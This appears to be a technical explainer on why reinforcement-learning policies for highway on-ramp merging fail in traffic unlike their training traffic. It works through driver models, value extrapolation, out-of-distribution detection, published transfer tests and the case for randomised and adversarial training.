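# Reinforcement-learning policies for highway lane merging: why they fail on novel traffic and how to detect it

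## The merging task and how a policy learns it

In highway merging, a vehicle on an entrance ramp joins the traffic on the main road. That traffic generally has priority, so the merging vehicle has to match its speed and find a gap before the ramp lane ends. Many researchers try to automate merging with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

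Training produces a merging policy, a learned function that maps what the merging car observes to an action such as accelerating, braking or changing lane. The car that the policy controls is the ego vehicle, and all the others are surrounding vehicles. Training usually takes place in a simulator, because trial and error on a real motorway would cause crashes. In the simulator, fairly simple formulas control the surrounding vehicles. These formulas, together with the traffic densities and road layouts, make up the training traffic. A policy that merges well in the training traffic can still crash or stall in novel traffic, which is traffic that differs from the training traffic in behaviour, density or composition.

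### An acceleration lane that ends

At a typical on-ramp, an acceleration lane runs beside the main road for a few hundred metres, and the driver must merge before it ends. Schester (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with an ordinary lane change, which a driver can usually put off. The merging driver also cannot tell in advance whether the other traffic will let the car in, block it or ignore it.

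The running example is a 250 m acceleration lane that the ego vehicle enters at 25 m/s (90 km/h). At constant speed, it reaches the end in 10 seconds. At ten decisions a second, the policy makes 100 decisions, one every 2.5 m. These figures are ordinary. Schester cites 256 m as the ramp length that the US Department of Transportation recommends, and *Decision-Making under On-Ramp merge Scenarios by Distributional Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Kong, Guan and colleagues, 2021) also runs its simulated merge at ten steps a second. The policy in that paper can brake at 3 m/s² at most. At that rate, a car needs about 104 m to stop from 25 m/s, so if the ego vehicle holds its speed for more than roughly 5.8 seconds, it can no longer stop before the lane ends.

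Now suppose the cars on the main road are 0.8 seconds apart, a spacing Schester uses in tests as aggressive but realistic. At 25 m/s, the gap between two of them is 20 m. A 5 m car that merges into the exact middle has 7.5 m, or 0.3 seconds, both ahead and behind. For the merge to be comfortable, the driver behind has to make room. Some drivers will, some will carry on as if the ramp were empty, and some will speed up and close the gap.

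A merging policy can also fail by waiting too long for a better gap. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, penalize their policy when its predicted path hits another vehicle, when it reaches the end of the lane without merging, and when it runs level with a car in the target lane. Roboticists call the overcautious failure the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stays where it is because its planner rates every forward move as too risky.

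### The merge as a decision process

Reinforcement learning requires the task to be expressed as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy should maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯.

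The policy's input is usually a short list of numbers about nearby vehicles. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) uses the positions and speeds of four neighbouring cars, along with the ego vehicle's own position, speed and acceleration. Kong and colleagues use 56 numbers, eight for the ego vehicle and its place on the road and six for each of eight surrounding vehicles (speed, heading, width, length and two distances). Some policies also receive data about traffic over a wider area, such as the one in *Z-Merge* (2025), which gets the average speed, density and queue lengths for whole zones of the road by radio.

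A merging policy either chooses manoeuvres or controls the car directly. Li and colleagues let the policy choose among five actions (left, right, accelerate, decelerate and hold), which a lower-level controller turns into steering and throttle. Kong and colleagues have the policy set the acceleration and front-wheel angle directly. Bouton and colleagues keep the car on a fixed path, so the policy only adjusts its acceleration, in steps of up to 1 m/s², and can also brake hard at 4 m/s².

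The reward reflects the designer's view of a good merge, and designers differ a lot. Bouton and colleagues give +1 for reaching a point 50 m past the merge, −1 for a collision, and nothing in between. Their discount factor of 0.95 per half-second step favors faster merges, since success after 10 seconds is worth about 0.36 and success after 20 seconds about 0.13. Kong and colleagues add rewards at every step for distance from other vehicles, speed, keeping to the lane, and comfort, which they measure through small penalties on yaw, steering and acceleration. They end each episode with +1000 for a merge and −200 for either a crash or a timeout. Because the final penalty for a crash is no larger than for a timeout, the per-step distance term has to provide most of the incentive to keep clear of other cars. In 10,000 simulated merges per policy, the policy trained without that term collided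 in 22.4% and the one trained with it in 11.0%.

Schester sets the penalty for an at-fault collision at a hundred times the reward for a successful merge. There is no agreed way to weigh a crash against a delay, and Mahajan and Zhang (2023) say in *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* that they tuned their reward weights by hand.

The transition function T gets less attention, mostly because researchers rarely write it down and leave it to the simulator. In a merge, the next state depends on the ego vehicle's action and on how every surrounding driver responds, so T includes those drivers' decision rules. Teng, Li and Huang (2026) make this explicit in *CARGO* for a version of the task in which several automated cars merge together. The human-driven vehicles appear in the state but do not learn, and their behavior enters through the transition probabilities. The exception is self-play, where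 copies of the learning policy drive all the vehicles. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) comes close to this, using one shared network to set the acceleration of the ramp car and of eight cars in the target lane.

Changing the driver model therefore changes the task. Even if the road, actions and reward stay the same, the decision process differs from the one the policy trained on. Designers can deliberately include more varied driver behaviour in T. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) randomly assigns each surrounding vehicle one of three driving styles in every episode of its two-lane highway experiments, and Kong and colleagues mix four types of driver, some cooperative and some adversarial. The policy then learns to cope with the mixture of drivers it trains on.

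### What the ego vehicle cannot observe

A list of positions and speeds leaves out what the other drivers intend. On the main road, a car that will brake for the ego vehicle can look identical to one that will not. This makes the merge a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state includes variables that the policy never receives.

Bouton and colleagues built a simulation around one such variable, a cooperation level c between 0 and 1 for each driver. A main-road driver yields if the merging car's time to the merge point is less than c times their own. If the merging car is 4 seconds away and the main-road car is 5 seconds away, a driver with c = 1 yields because 4 is less than 5, while a driver with c = 0.5 keeps going because 4 is greater than 2.5. A snapshot of the two cars would look the same in both cases.

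A car's movement over time gives some evidence of whether its driver is cooperative. The same team added a filter that estimates the probability of this for each observed car. At every step, the filter simulates the car forward under both hypotheses, compares the two predictions with what the car did, and updates the probability by Bayes' rule. If the observed movement is four times as likely from a cooperative driver, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.8. In 1,000 simulated merges into slow, dense traffic (about 5 m/s, with some gaps under 2 m), the policy given only positions and speeds collided in 2% of runs. Policies given either the true cooperation levels or the filter's estimates collided in about 0.6%. The filter made its predictions with the same driver model that ran the simulation, an advantage it would not have in a real car.

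Mahajan and Zhang also removed the uncertainty, by having one main-road car share its plan. That car followed one of four scripts: hold speed, move left, speed up or slow down. When it shared the script, all five training runs produced policies that did not crash. When it did not, one run in five failed to produce a crash-free policy for the car that held its speed, and two in five failed when the car slowed down late. Five runs is a small sample, but the failures occurred, as one would expect, when the main-road car stayed in the way.

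### Learning from simulated episodes

Training consists of episodes. In each one, the simulator places the vehicles, the policy drives until it merges, crashes or runs out of time, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy. The next episode has new positions and new drivers.

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns values. Q(o, a) is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a on observation o and choosing the best actions from then on. A neural network estimates it for each action, and driving amounts to picking the action with the highest estimate. During training the car sometimes takes a random action instead, so that it tries things the current estimates rate poorly. Every step leaves a record of the observation, the action, the reward r and the next observation o′. The records go into a large buffer, from which the algorithm draws small batches and adjusts the network to reduce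 the squared error

[r + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]²

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Suppose the network rates "accelerate" at 0.30, the step earns nothing, and the best action at the next step has a rating of 0.40. With γ = 0.95 the target is 0.38, so the estimate moves up from 0.30 towards 0.38. Over many such corrections, the value of a successful merge spreads backwards from the end of the episode to the decisions that led to it. Bouton and colleagues needed three million steps for this, which took about 40 minutes with a network of two small layers.

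Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the current policy drives a batch of episodes. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward should follow from each situation. The difference between what followed and what the critic predicted is the action's advantage, A. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. The risk is that one lucky batch pushes the policy too far, so PPO limits each update. It takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

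min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.12. The algorithm then throws the batch away and the updated policy drives a fresh one.

Much of the merging work combines these two ideas in actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses the action and another estimates its value. Kong and colleagues, Schester, and Li and colleagues all use actor-critic methods.

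Training does not guarantee a sensible policy. When Bouton and colleagues trained a policy in dense traffic from the start, it learned to stand still in the merge lane, where it avoided collisions but never merged. They solved this by starting with lighter traffic and raising the density later. The network's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a policy in use responds to unfamiliar drivers with the estimates it learned from its training traffic.

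### The Intelligent Driver Model

The most common source of surrounding drivers is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It gives a car's acceleration from its own speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the closing speed Δv (own speed minus that of the car in front):

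dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (D/s)²]

D = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, a is the maximum acceleration and b is a comfortable rate of braking. The desired gap, D, is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, a distance vT that keeps a time headway of T seconds, and a term that grows when the car is closing in on the one ahead. On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes and the car accelerates gently up to v₀. When the actual gap falls below the desired one, that term dominates and the car brakes.

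In *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, Treiber, Kesting and Helbing give such a driver the parameters v₀ = 128 km/h, T = 1.1 s, a = 1 m/s², b = 1.5 m/s² and s₀ = 2 m. If a main-road car is travelling at 25 m/s, 60 m behind another at the same speed, its desired gap is 29.5 m and it accelerates at about 0.5 m/s². The ego vehicle does not affect this calculation while it is still in the acceleration lane. When it moves across at 22 m/s, 20 m ahead of the main-road car, the desired gap immediately jumps to about 60 m and the formula returns an emergency-stop deceleration of about 8.3 m/s².

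Real drivers take time to react. *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019) assumes a mean reaction time of 1.2 seconds for its simulated human drivers, during which a closing speed of 3 m/s would use up 3.6 m of the gap. An IDM driver reacts without delay, never misjudges a distance or a speed, and responds only to the car directly in front. Its inventors designed it to be free of collisions. In its basic form it stays in its lane, so the simulator that Mahajan and Zhang use has to add a separate model for lane changes. Most important for merging, a plain IDM driver ignores cars that are still on the ramp. It will not yield to one or speed up to shut one out, though it may close a gap by accident while catching up with its own leader. Bouton and colleagues had to add the cooperation level for this reason.

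The simplification is easier to justify for large-scale traffic than for merging. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing added reaction delays, estimation errors and the human habit of anticipating several cars ahead to the IDM. They found that the effects largely cancelled, leaving the patterns of waves and jams along kilometres of road much the same. There is much less reason to expect this in a merge, which depends on what one driver does within a second or two.

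### Uncertainty, detectors and thresholds

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters in use. An observation, transition or whole trajectory is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlikely under the training distribution. Heavier traffic than any in training is detectable from a single observation because the gaps are unusually small. If drivers no longer yield, each observation may look ordinary while the transitions between observations are unusual, so checking observations alone could miss the change.

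Uncertainty also comes in two forms. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training experience, so more data could reduce it. For example, if the training traffic contained no lorries, the policy's estimates about merging in front of one are epistemically uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the traffic itself. If half of all drivers who look alike from the ramp yield, more training will confirm that proportion but won't make it easier to predict whether the next driver will yield. Watching that driver for another second might help, because it gives the policy more information about that particular car.

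A detector scores how unfamiliar a situation is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe how well it works. The true-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar situations that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of familiar situations that set it off.

Take nine merges. Five are in familiar traffic and score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Four are in novel traffic and score 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The rates depend on where the threshold goes:

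| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.45 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

No threshold catches every novel merge without a false alarm, because the scores overlap. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for all thresholds and report the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. The novel merge scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

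A car, however, has to run the detector at one threshold, and AUROC does not measure how many false alarms occur at that threshold. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per decision or per merge. In the running example, a detector that scores every decision produces 100 scores per merge, so a false-positive rate of 1% per decision means an average of one false alarm in every ordinary merge.

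## Why a policy trained on one kind of traffic fails on another

A trained merging policy outputs an action in any traffic, whether or not similar traffic appeared in its training. The quality of that action depends on what has changed since training, and the change can take three forms.

The policy's observations may fall outside the range it trained on, even if drivers follow the same rules as before. For example, a policy trained with 20 m gaps at 25 m/s might encounter 8 m gaps or a queue moving at 7 m/s.

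The transition function T(s, a, s′) may change while the observations stay similar to those in training. Cars at familiar distances and speeds then move differently because their drivers brake later, follow more closely, or stop and start.

Finally, drivers may react differently to the ego vehicle. Strictly, this is also a change in T, but it deserves separate treatment because it changes the effect of the policy's own actions. For example, a driver who keeps a normal distance from the car ahead may still refuse to let anyone in from the ramp. If the main-road traffic would move differently from the training traffic even with the ramp empty, the transitions have changed in general. A difference that appears only when a car tries to merge is a change in the drivers' reactions.

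Real traffic will often combine all of these. Rush hour brings smaller gaps, more stopping and starting, and probably less patience with merging cars.

### A follower who brakes and one who accelerates

Suppose the ego vehicle merges 20 m ahead of a follower, with both travelling at 25 m/s, and then holds its speed. If the follower's acceleration is a, in m/s², the gap after t seconds is 20 − ½at² metres. One follower might brake gently to make room (a = −1), while another might speed up (a = 1.5).

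| Time after the move | Gap if the follower brakes | Gap if it accelerates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.00 m | 20.00 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 s | 20.13 m | 19.81 m | 0.31 m |
| 1 s | 20.50 m | 19.25 m | 1.25 m |
| 2 s | 22.00 m | 17.00 m | 5.00 m |
| 3 s | 24.50 m | 13.25 m | 11.25 m |

After 3 seconds the accelerating follower is travelling at 29.5 m/s. If neither car changes what it is doing, they collide about 5.2 seconds after the move.

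The first observation is the same for both followers, so any function of that observation alone, such as the policy's action, a value estimate or a detector's score, has the same output for both. A larger network or more training would not help. If the observation includes the follower's acceleration, the difference appears only once the driver presses a pedal. The evidence is in how the observation changes from one step to the next, and it builds up slowly at first. After half a second, the policy has made five more decisions and the two gaps differ by 31 cm.

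The accelerating follower is novel if the training traffic had no followers like it. Training could teach the policy to leave more room if some followers accelerated to close the gap, but not if they all braked.

### Value estimates without support

Training adjusts a network only at the observations that occur in training. On other observations, its output depends on how the fitted function extrapolates. *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging* (Lubars, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses a common design with two hidden layers of rectified linear units. Each unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, so the network is piecewise linear. Far enough outside the training data, its output continues in a straight line.

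An example with invented numbers shows how this can cause a crash. Suppose a deep Q-network has trained only on gaps between 20 m and 30 m. Its estimated value is 0.60 for merging into a 20 m gap, 0.80 for merging into a 30 m gap, and 0.30 for waiting. If the estimate for merging keeps falling linearly below 20 m, it is 0.40 at 10 m, which is still higher than the estimate for waiting, so the ego vehicle merges. The true value might be −0.5, because most merges into such a gap end in a collision, but training included no gaps that short to correct the estimate. A network with different starting weights might have underestimated the value of merging instead, and the ego vehicle would then wait on the ramp.

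The network's overestimates are more likely to affect the driving than its underestimates, because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate and so tends to choose overrated actions. When the policy tries an overrated action during training and crashes, the update lowers the estimate. In use, the estimates are no longer updated, so the policy makes the same mistake every time the situation recurs.

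In an actor-critic policy, the network that chooses the action extrapolates too, so the problem affects the action directly.

### Habits that depend on obliging drivers

A policy learns whatever earns reward in its training traffic, including tactics that work only because of how the simulated drivers behave. IDM drivers are especially forgiving once a car is in front of them, because they react instantly.

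Suppose the ego vehicle merges 5 m ahead of a follower while travelling 3 m/s more slowly. A simulated driver who brakes immediately, at a moderate 3 m/s², matches its speed in one second and closes 1.5 m of the gap, so the merge succeeds and the policy is rewarded. A person with a reaction time of 1.2 seconds closes 3.6 m before braking and another 1.5 m while braking at the same rate. The total is 5.1 m, 10 cm more than the gap, so the vehicles collide. A policy trained on thousands of drivers who brake immediately has no basis for treating 5 m as too short, and the scene at the moment of merging looks the same whichever driver is behind.

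A less obvious version of this problem appears in *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bae and colleagues, 2019). The policy changes lanes in near-stationary traffic before its own lane ends, and it learned to probe repeatedly into the target lane until it found a safe spot. When the ego vehicle is at the edge of a simulated driver's field of view, that driver slows down with a probability that is high for cooperative drivers and low for aggressive ones. But every driver yields fully to a car directly in front, so getting far enough into the lane always works in the simulator, even with aggressive drivers. It usually works on real roads too, but the policy's training included no drivers who fail to yield because they are looking at a phone.

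Conversely, a policy trained among drivers who never make room will learn to wait for natural gaps. It would be needlessly slow among more courteous drivers, and it might never merge in dense traffic, where the only gaps are those that drivers open deliberately.

### Intentions inferred from a short history

A policy cannot tell from a single observation whether a driver will yield, so developers commonly give it the last few observations and let it learn to infer the driver's intention. Kamran's doctoral thesis, *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty* (2024), examines why policies trained this way transfer badly to new traffic.

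A short history contains little evidence. In the thesis's intersection experiments, the policies received the last five observations and made a decision every 0.3 seconds. With one observation stored per decision, the history covers 1.2 seconds. In the follower example, the two gaps come to differ by 1.8 m over that time, and the two speeds by 3 m/s. These differences are large enough to be useful, but not much larger than the random measurement errors added in the same experiments, which had standard deviations of 1 m for distance and 2 m/s for speed.

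The harder problem is that the policy learns a link between drivers' movements and their intentions that may hold only in its training traffic. Kamran gives the example of a policy that learned to recognise cooperative drivers from data in one country and then drives in another. Cooperative drivers in the new country may open a smaller gap, or change lanes instead of slowing down. The policy never learned to associate those movements with cooperation.

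A policy can fail on new traffic simply because drivers brake at a different point. A courteous driver who wants to slow from 10 m/s to 5 m/s before the merge point needs 37.5 m when braking at 1 m/s², so the intention is visible early. At 5 m/s² the driver needs only 7.5 m, and until then looks the same as one who does not intend to yield. A policy trained among early brakers will interpret constant speed 20 m before the merge point as a refusal to yield. It may also make the more dangerous mistake of assuming that a driver who slows for some other reason is making room.

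A longer history contains more evidence, but it also enlarges the input, so the policy needs more training data to cover the possible sequences. When Kamran compared history lengths on a merging task, longer ones improved the policies somewhat. Those policies still needed more training than one that received the drivers' true intentions, and they never reached the same reward.

### Small errors that add up

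Each action a merging policy takes changes its next observation, so a mistake can affect the inputs that follow. An image classifier does not have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph does not change the next one.

Suppose that in the running example the ego vehicle slows to merge behind a main-road car, because in the training traffic the next driver always left room. It brakes at 1.4 m/s² for 5 seconds, slowing from 25 m/s to 18 m/s and using 107.5 m of the 250 m lane. This time the next driver closes the gap. The ego vehicle is now 7 m/s slower than the traffic beside it, with 142.5 m of lane left. Training rarely produced this state, because the gap had always opened by then.

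The policy has to choose well here, using estimates based on little data. Getting back to 25 m/s at 1.5 m/s² takes about 100 m, so the ego vehicle can hold 18 m/s for roughly 2.3 more seconds before it can no longer match the traffic's speed by the end of the lane. The original misjudgement was mild and recoverable, but it put the car in a situation where the policy is less reliable, and another poor choice there would leave it even fewer options.

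Lubars and colleagues found a similar problem when they let a planner override their policy to keep the car safe. In some scenarios, the planner's interventions put the car in a state unfamiliar to the policy.

Small changes in how other drivers behave compound over a merge. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities T at every step. The policy is the same in both kinds of traffic, so the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities in the two depends only on T. If each transition is 5% less likely in the training traffic than in the novel traffic, the difference is hard to notice at any single step. Over a merge of 100 decisions, the ratio is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, which makes the trajectory about 170 times less likely in the training traffic.

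### Tests with unfamiliar speeds and spacings

The clearest measurements of this failure come from a six-year-old study by Lubars and colleagues, who trained merging policies in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. They used deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. The controlled car starts on a ramp about 160 m before the merge point. The policy receives 20 numbers describing this car and the four nearest main-road cars, and it controls the rate at which the car's acceleration changes.

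The team set up five kinds of traffic that differ only in speed and in the time between cars. In all five, drivers follow the Krauss car-following model and brake if necessary to avoid a collision. For each kind of traffic, the team trained three policies and kept the best. Tested on 4,000 merges in the traffic they had trained on, these policies crashed in 0.225% to 0.8% of them.

Two of the policies were then tested in traffic they had not been trained on. The gaps in the table are calculated from the published speeds and headways, using a car length of 5 m. The last column gives the crash rate of a policy trained on the test traffic.

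| Training traffic | Test traffic | Crash rate | Crash rate of a policy trained on the test traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s, gaps 7.6–13.2 m | 7 m/s, gaps 3.4–9 m | 21.2% | 0.225% |
| 7 m/s, gaps 7.6–13.2 m | 7 m/s, gaps 11.8–17.4 m | 1.025% | 0.325% |
| 11 m/s, gaps 8.2–17 m | 7 m/s, gaps 3.4–9 m | 85.1% | 0.225% |
| 11 m/s, gaps 8.2–17 m | 15 m/s, gaps 13–25 m | 18.8% | 0.225% |

Unfamiliar traffic is the likely cause of the extra crashes. Denser traffic is harder for every policy, but the last column helps show that this doesn't account for the increase. A policy with suitable training crashed in 0.225% of merges in the same slow, dense traffic where another policy crashed in 85.1%. In the bottom row, the test traffic has wider gaps than the training traffic, so difficulty cannot explain why the policy still crashed in nearly a fifth of merges.

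The policy that moved to lighter traffic at the same speed did reasonably well, crashing in 1.025% of merges, compared with 0.8% in the traffic it was trained on. The two transfers with a change of speed went much worse than their counterparts without one. Speed may therefore matter more than spacing, but each row describes only one trained network, the best of three, so the difference may not hold in general.

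Speed could plausibly matter, though, because a policy trained only on traffic moving at about 11 m/s can do well by always heading for that speed, without learning to match the speed of the main road. In 7 m/s traffic, it would arrive 4 m/s too fast and use up a 6 m gap in 1.5 seconds. The other measurements fit this explanation, as the transferred policy seems to have rushed and then corrected. Its successful merges took 23.8 seconds on average, against 25.0 for the policy trained on slow traffic, and its mean jerk, a measure of how abruptly the acceleration changes, was more than twice as high.

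Every episode in these tests ended in either a merge or a collision, so all the failures were crashes and the policies never stalled on the ramp. The driver model stayed the same throughout, so the tests provide little evidence about how the policies handle unfamiliar drivers. Lubars and colleagues expected their findings to be largely independent of the driver model but did not test this.

A year earlier, Saxena and colleagues had reported a much milder effect. They tested their policy on 60 combinations of vehicle count and gap size, and its success rate fell only slightly as the traffic became harder. With 60 vehicles and 8 m gaps, for example, it succeeded in 93.5% of attempts. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the benchmark randomly varies the number of vehicles from 1 to 100 and the initial gaps from 0.5 m to 3 m, so most of the combinations probably resembled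 the policy's training traffic. The 8 m gaps are outside that range, but they make merging easier, and the one transfer that went well for Lubars and colleagues was also to easier traffic.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (June 2026) reports the most recent of these tests, which covers a wider range of densities. The policies train at one medium density, with 24 surrounding vehicles at headways of 10–20 m. They then drive at six densities, ranging from 8 vehicles at headways of 20–30 m to 44 vehicles at 5–10 m, with 100 episodes per condition. The test uses a straight two-lane road in the CARLA driving simulator, so it covers highway driving and lane changes. The study's ramp experiments all use the medium density.

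The safety of a plain deep Q-network declined more than that of any other method as traffic became denser. Several versions with added safety rules did better but were still sensitive to density. The study's own method, which checks each proposed action against a safe-distance rule, stayed nearly free of collisions at all six densities. It therefore handled unfamiliar densities well, though presumably in good part because the rule applies at any density.

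These results agree with the 2020 tests in direction but are weaker evidence about the cause. The plain network performed poorly even in the study's main two-lane results, where only 8.6% of its episodes were free of collisions. No policy was trained at the other densities, so the results don't separate the effect of unfamiliar traffic from the effect of difficult traffic. Safety also varied across the densities for ten human drivers, who used the same simulator with a steering wheel and a headset. The large numbers from 2020 therefore still rest on one simulator, one learning algorithm and two transferred policies.

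### Tests with drivers who move or react differently

Drivers' behaviour is harder to change cleanly than their speed, and several tests that appear to change it use behaviour the policy had already encountered.

Saxena and colleagues compared ordinary dense traffic with traffic in which half the vehicles repeatedly stop and start. The road held 60 vehicles, each 4 m long, with gaps of 0.5–3 m between them. To succeed, the ego vehicle had to change lanes within 40 seconds and then stay in the new lane for 5 seconds. It failed if it collided, left the road, or ran out of road or time.

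| Other drivers | Success without stop-and-go | Success with stop-and-go |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 90% | 85.5% |
| Mixed | 90.5% | 87% |
| Aggressive | 87% | 80% |

With 100 episodes per setting, chance could explain much of any single drop, though all three are in the same direction. Successful lane changes also took 16–18 seconds instead of 11–12. The paper concludes that the distribution of drivers does not affect the policy. That is slightly overstated, given the 80% in the bottom row, but the policy still performed well.

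The paper shows training curves for both experiments, which suggests that the policy trained with stop-and-go drivers before it was tested with them. If so, the result shows that one policy can learn to handle a varied mixture of drivers, but not how it would handle drivers from outside that mixture. Every driver in this simulator yields to a car directly in front, so even the aggressive setting never included a follower who refuses to let the ego vehicle in.

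The policies in Schester's ramp-entry study also mostly succeeded. They were trained by self-play, with learning vehicles on both the ramp and the main road. In training, each main-road car either held its speed, accelerated at random, or followed a learned policy that reacts to the other cars. The tests then varied the ramp length and starting positions. With one merging car and two cars on the main road, no collisions occurred on ramps of 60 m or longer. Results on those ramps were similar with a second car on the ramp and a continuing stream of traffic, except that one starting position on a 100 m ramp led to a collision half the time.

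Most of the failures were on short ramps. On a 20 m ramp, cars that started nearly level collided every time, but Schester calculated that many such collisions are unavoidable on ramps of 40 m or less, even with ideal driving. The same calculation showed no unavoidable collisions on 50 m ramps, yet in the fuller scene the policy collided there in 17% to 60% of runs from three neighbouring starting positions.

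The study is a limited test of novel traffic because the main-road cars used the same kinds of behaviour as in training, and the tests of the fuller scene left out reactive behaviour. The time between cars, 0.8 seconds, was also within the training range of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Another limitation is that the study chose its network by saving a copy every 25,000 episodes, testing each one, and keeping the best performer. In the fuller scene, that was the copy from 4.325 million episodes, out of 10 million. Later copies got worse, and eventually the network did nothing but brake as hard as it could. Developers can use this method to pick the best copy for known traffic, but they have no equivalent for traffic that nobody has simulated yet.

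*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* includes some scenarios with deliberately hostile drivers. When the ego vehicle comes close, a car in the next lane may swerve across, with a probability of 1 in 9 for aggressive drivers and 1 in 27 for cautious ones. In the merging task, this cut the share of collision-free episodes from 97.3% to 62.0% for the plain network and from 100% to 95.4% for the full method. However, the study reports separate training results for the hostile scenarios, so the policies had apparently trained in them, and the drops mostly or entirely reflect the difficulty of the traffic rather than its novelty.

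Kamran's thesis comes closest to testing a change in drivers' reactions in isolation. It uses a simulated merge in which some drivers cooperate and others don't. Cooperative drivers treat the ego vehicle as if it were already ahead of them in their lane, and keep a safe distance from it. In one version they brake early and gently, opening a large gap. In another they hold their speed until just before the merge area and then brake hard. A third version mixes the two. A policy can be trained in one version and tested in the others, which changes how drivers show their intentions without changing the intentions themselves.

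Policies that received the drivers' true intentions collided in only 1% or 2% of episodes in every combination of training and test traffic. The training traffic mainly affected how long the merge took. In all three versions, policies trained with early brakers needed 52 to 54 seconds per episode, and those trained with late brakers needed 48 to 49. The early-brake policies had only learned to use large gaps, so they let most late-braking drivers pass, including those who would have made room.

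This suggests that the change in how drivers braked caused little difficulty as long as the policy had information about who would yield. But no real car has that information. Policies that had to infer intentions from a history of observations depended more on the traffic they had trained in. Those trained with late brakers earned more reward in all three versions than those trained with early brakers. A policy trained on all three versions at once did better than the late-brake policy among early brakers and about as well in the other two versions.

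Kamran also tested a policy that gets other drivers' intentions from a separate predictor. In the new traffic, the policy stayed fixed while the predictor kept learning from recorded trajectories labelled with the drivers' true intentions. Over ten rounds of 100 episodes, the reward rose considerably and passed that of both history-based policies trained in a single version. Since the policy never changed, the improvement came from better predictions of who would yield. But it took hundreds of merges, and a car that meets an unfamiliar kind of driver has to deal with that driver in the current merge.

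## The case for training on more varied traffic

If a merging policy fails because its training traffic was too narrow, the most direct remedy is to vary that traffic until little on the road is novel. Tests by Lubars and colleagues support this. In the traffic where a transferred policy crashed most often, a policy trained in that traffic rarely crashed. The policy that Kamran trained with both early and late brakers also performed well in every version of the merge.

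A policy that has learned to handle drivers who won't yield doesn't have to recognise such a driver as unusual, raise an alarm and hand over to a fallback in the few seconds before the lane ends. The training traffic doesn't need to include every possible driver. If it is varied enough, a new driver's behaviour will usually fall between behaviours in the training data, where a network's estimates tend to be more reliable than they are outside that data.

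### Randomised drivers and hostile ones

The simplest method draws each surrounding driver's parameters, such as the five in the IDM, at random at the start of an episode. If the time headway ranges from 0.5 to 2 seconds instead of staying at 1.1, a follower's desired gap at 25 m/s can be anywhere from 14.5 m to 52 m. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a driving simulator and training method from Applied Intuition, also lets IDM vehicles switch between default, assertive and cautious modes during an episode. A policy trained this way can't rely on a driver who has been courteous for three seconds to stay courteous.

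Random draws seldom produce the worst drivers, though. Suppose a follower is dangerous only when all five parameters fall in the most aggressive tenth of their ranges. Independent draws would produce about one such driver in 100,000, so a few thousand training episodes will probably never include one.

Adversarial training searches for such drivers instead of waiting for them to turn up. The developer holds the merging policy fixed and trains a second policy to drive a surrounding vehicle, with a reward for making the ego vehicle fail. Then the developer holds the hostile driver fixed, trains the merging policy against it, and repeats the cycle. If J(π, d) is the expected reward of merging policy π among drivers d, the aim is to find

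max over π of [ min over d in D of J(π, d) ]

where D is the set of drivers that the adversary may become.

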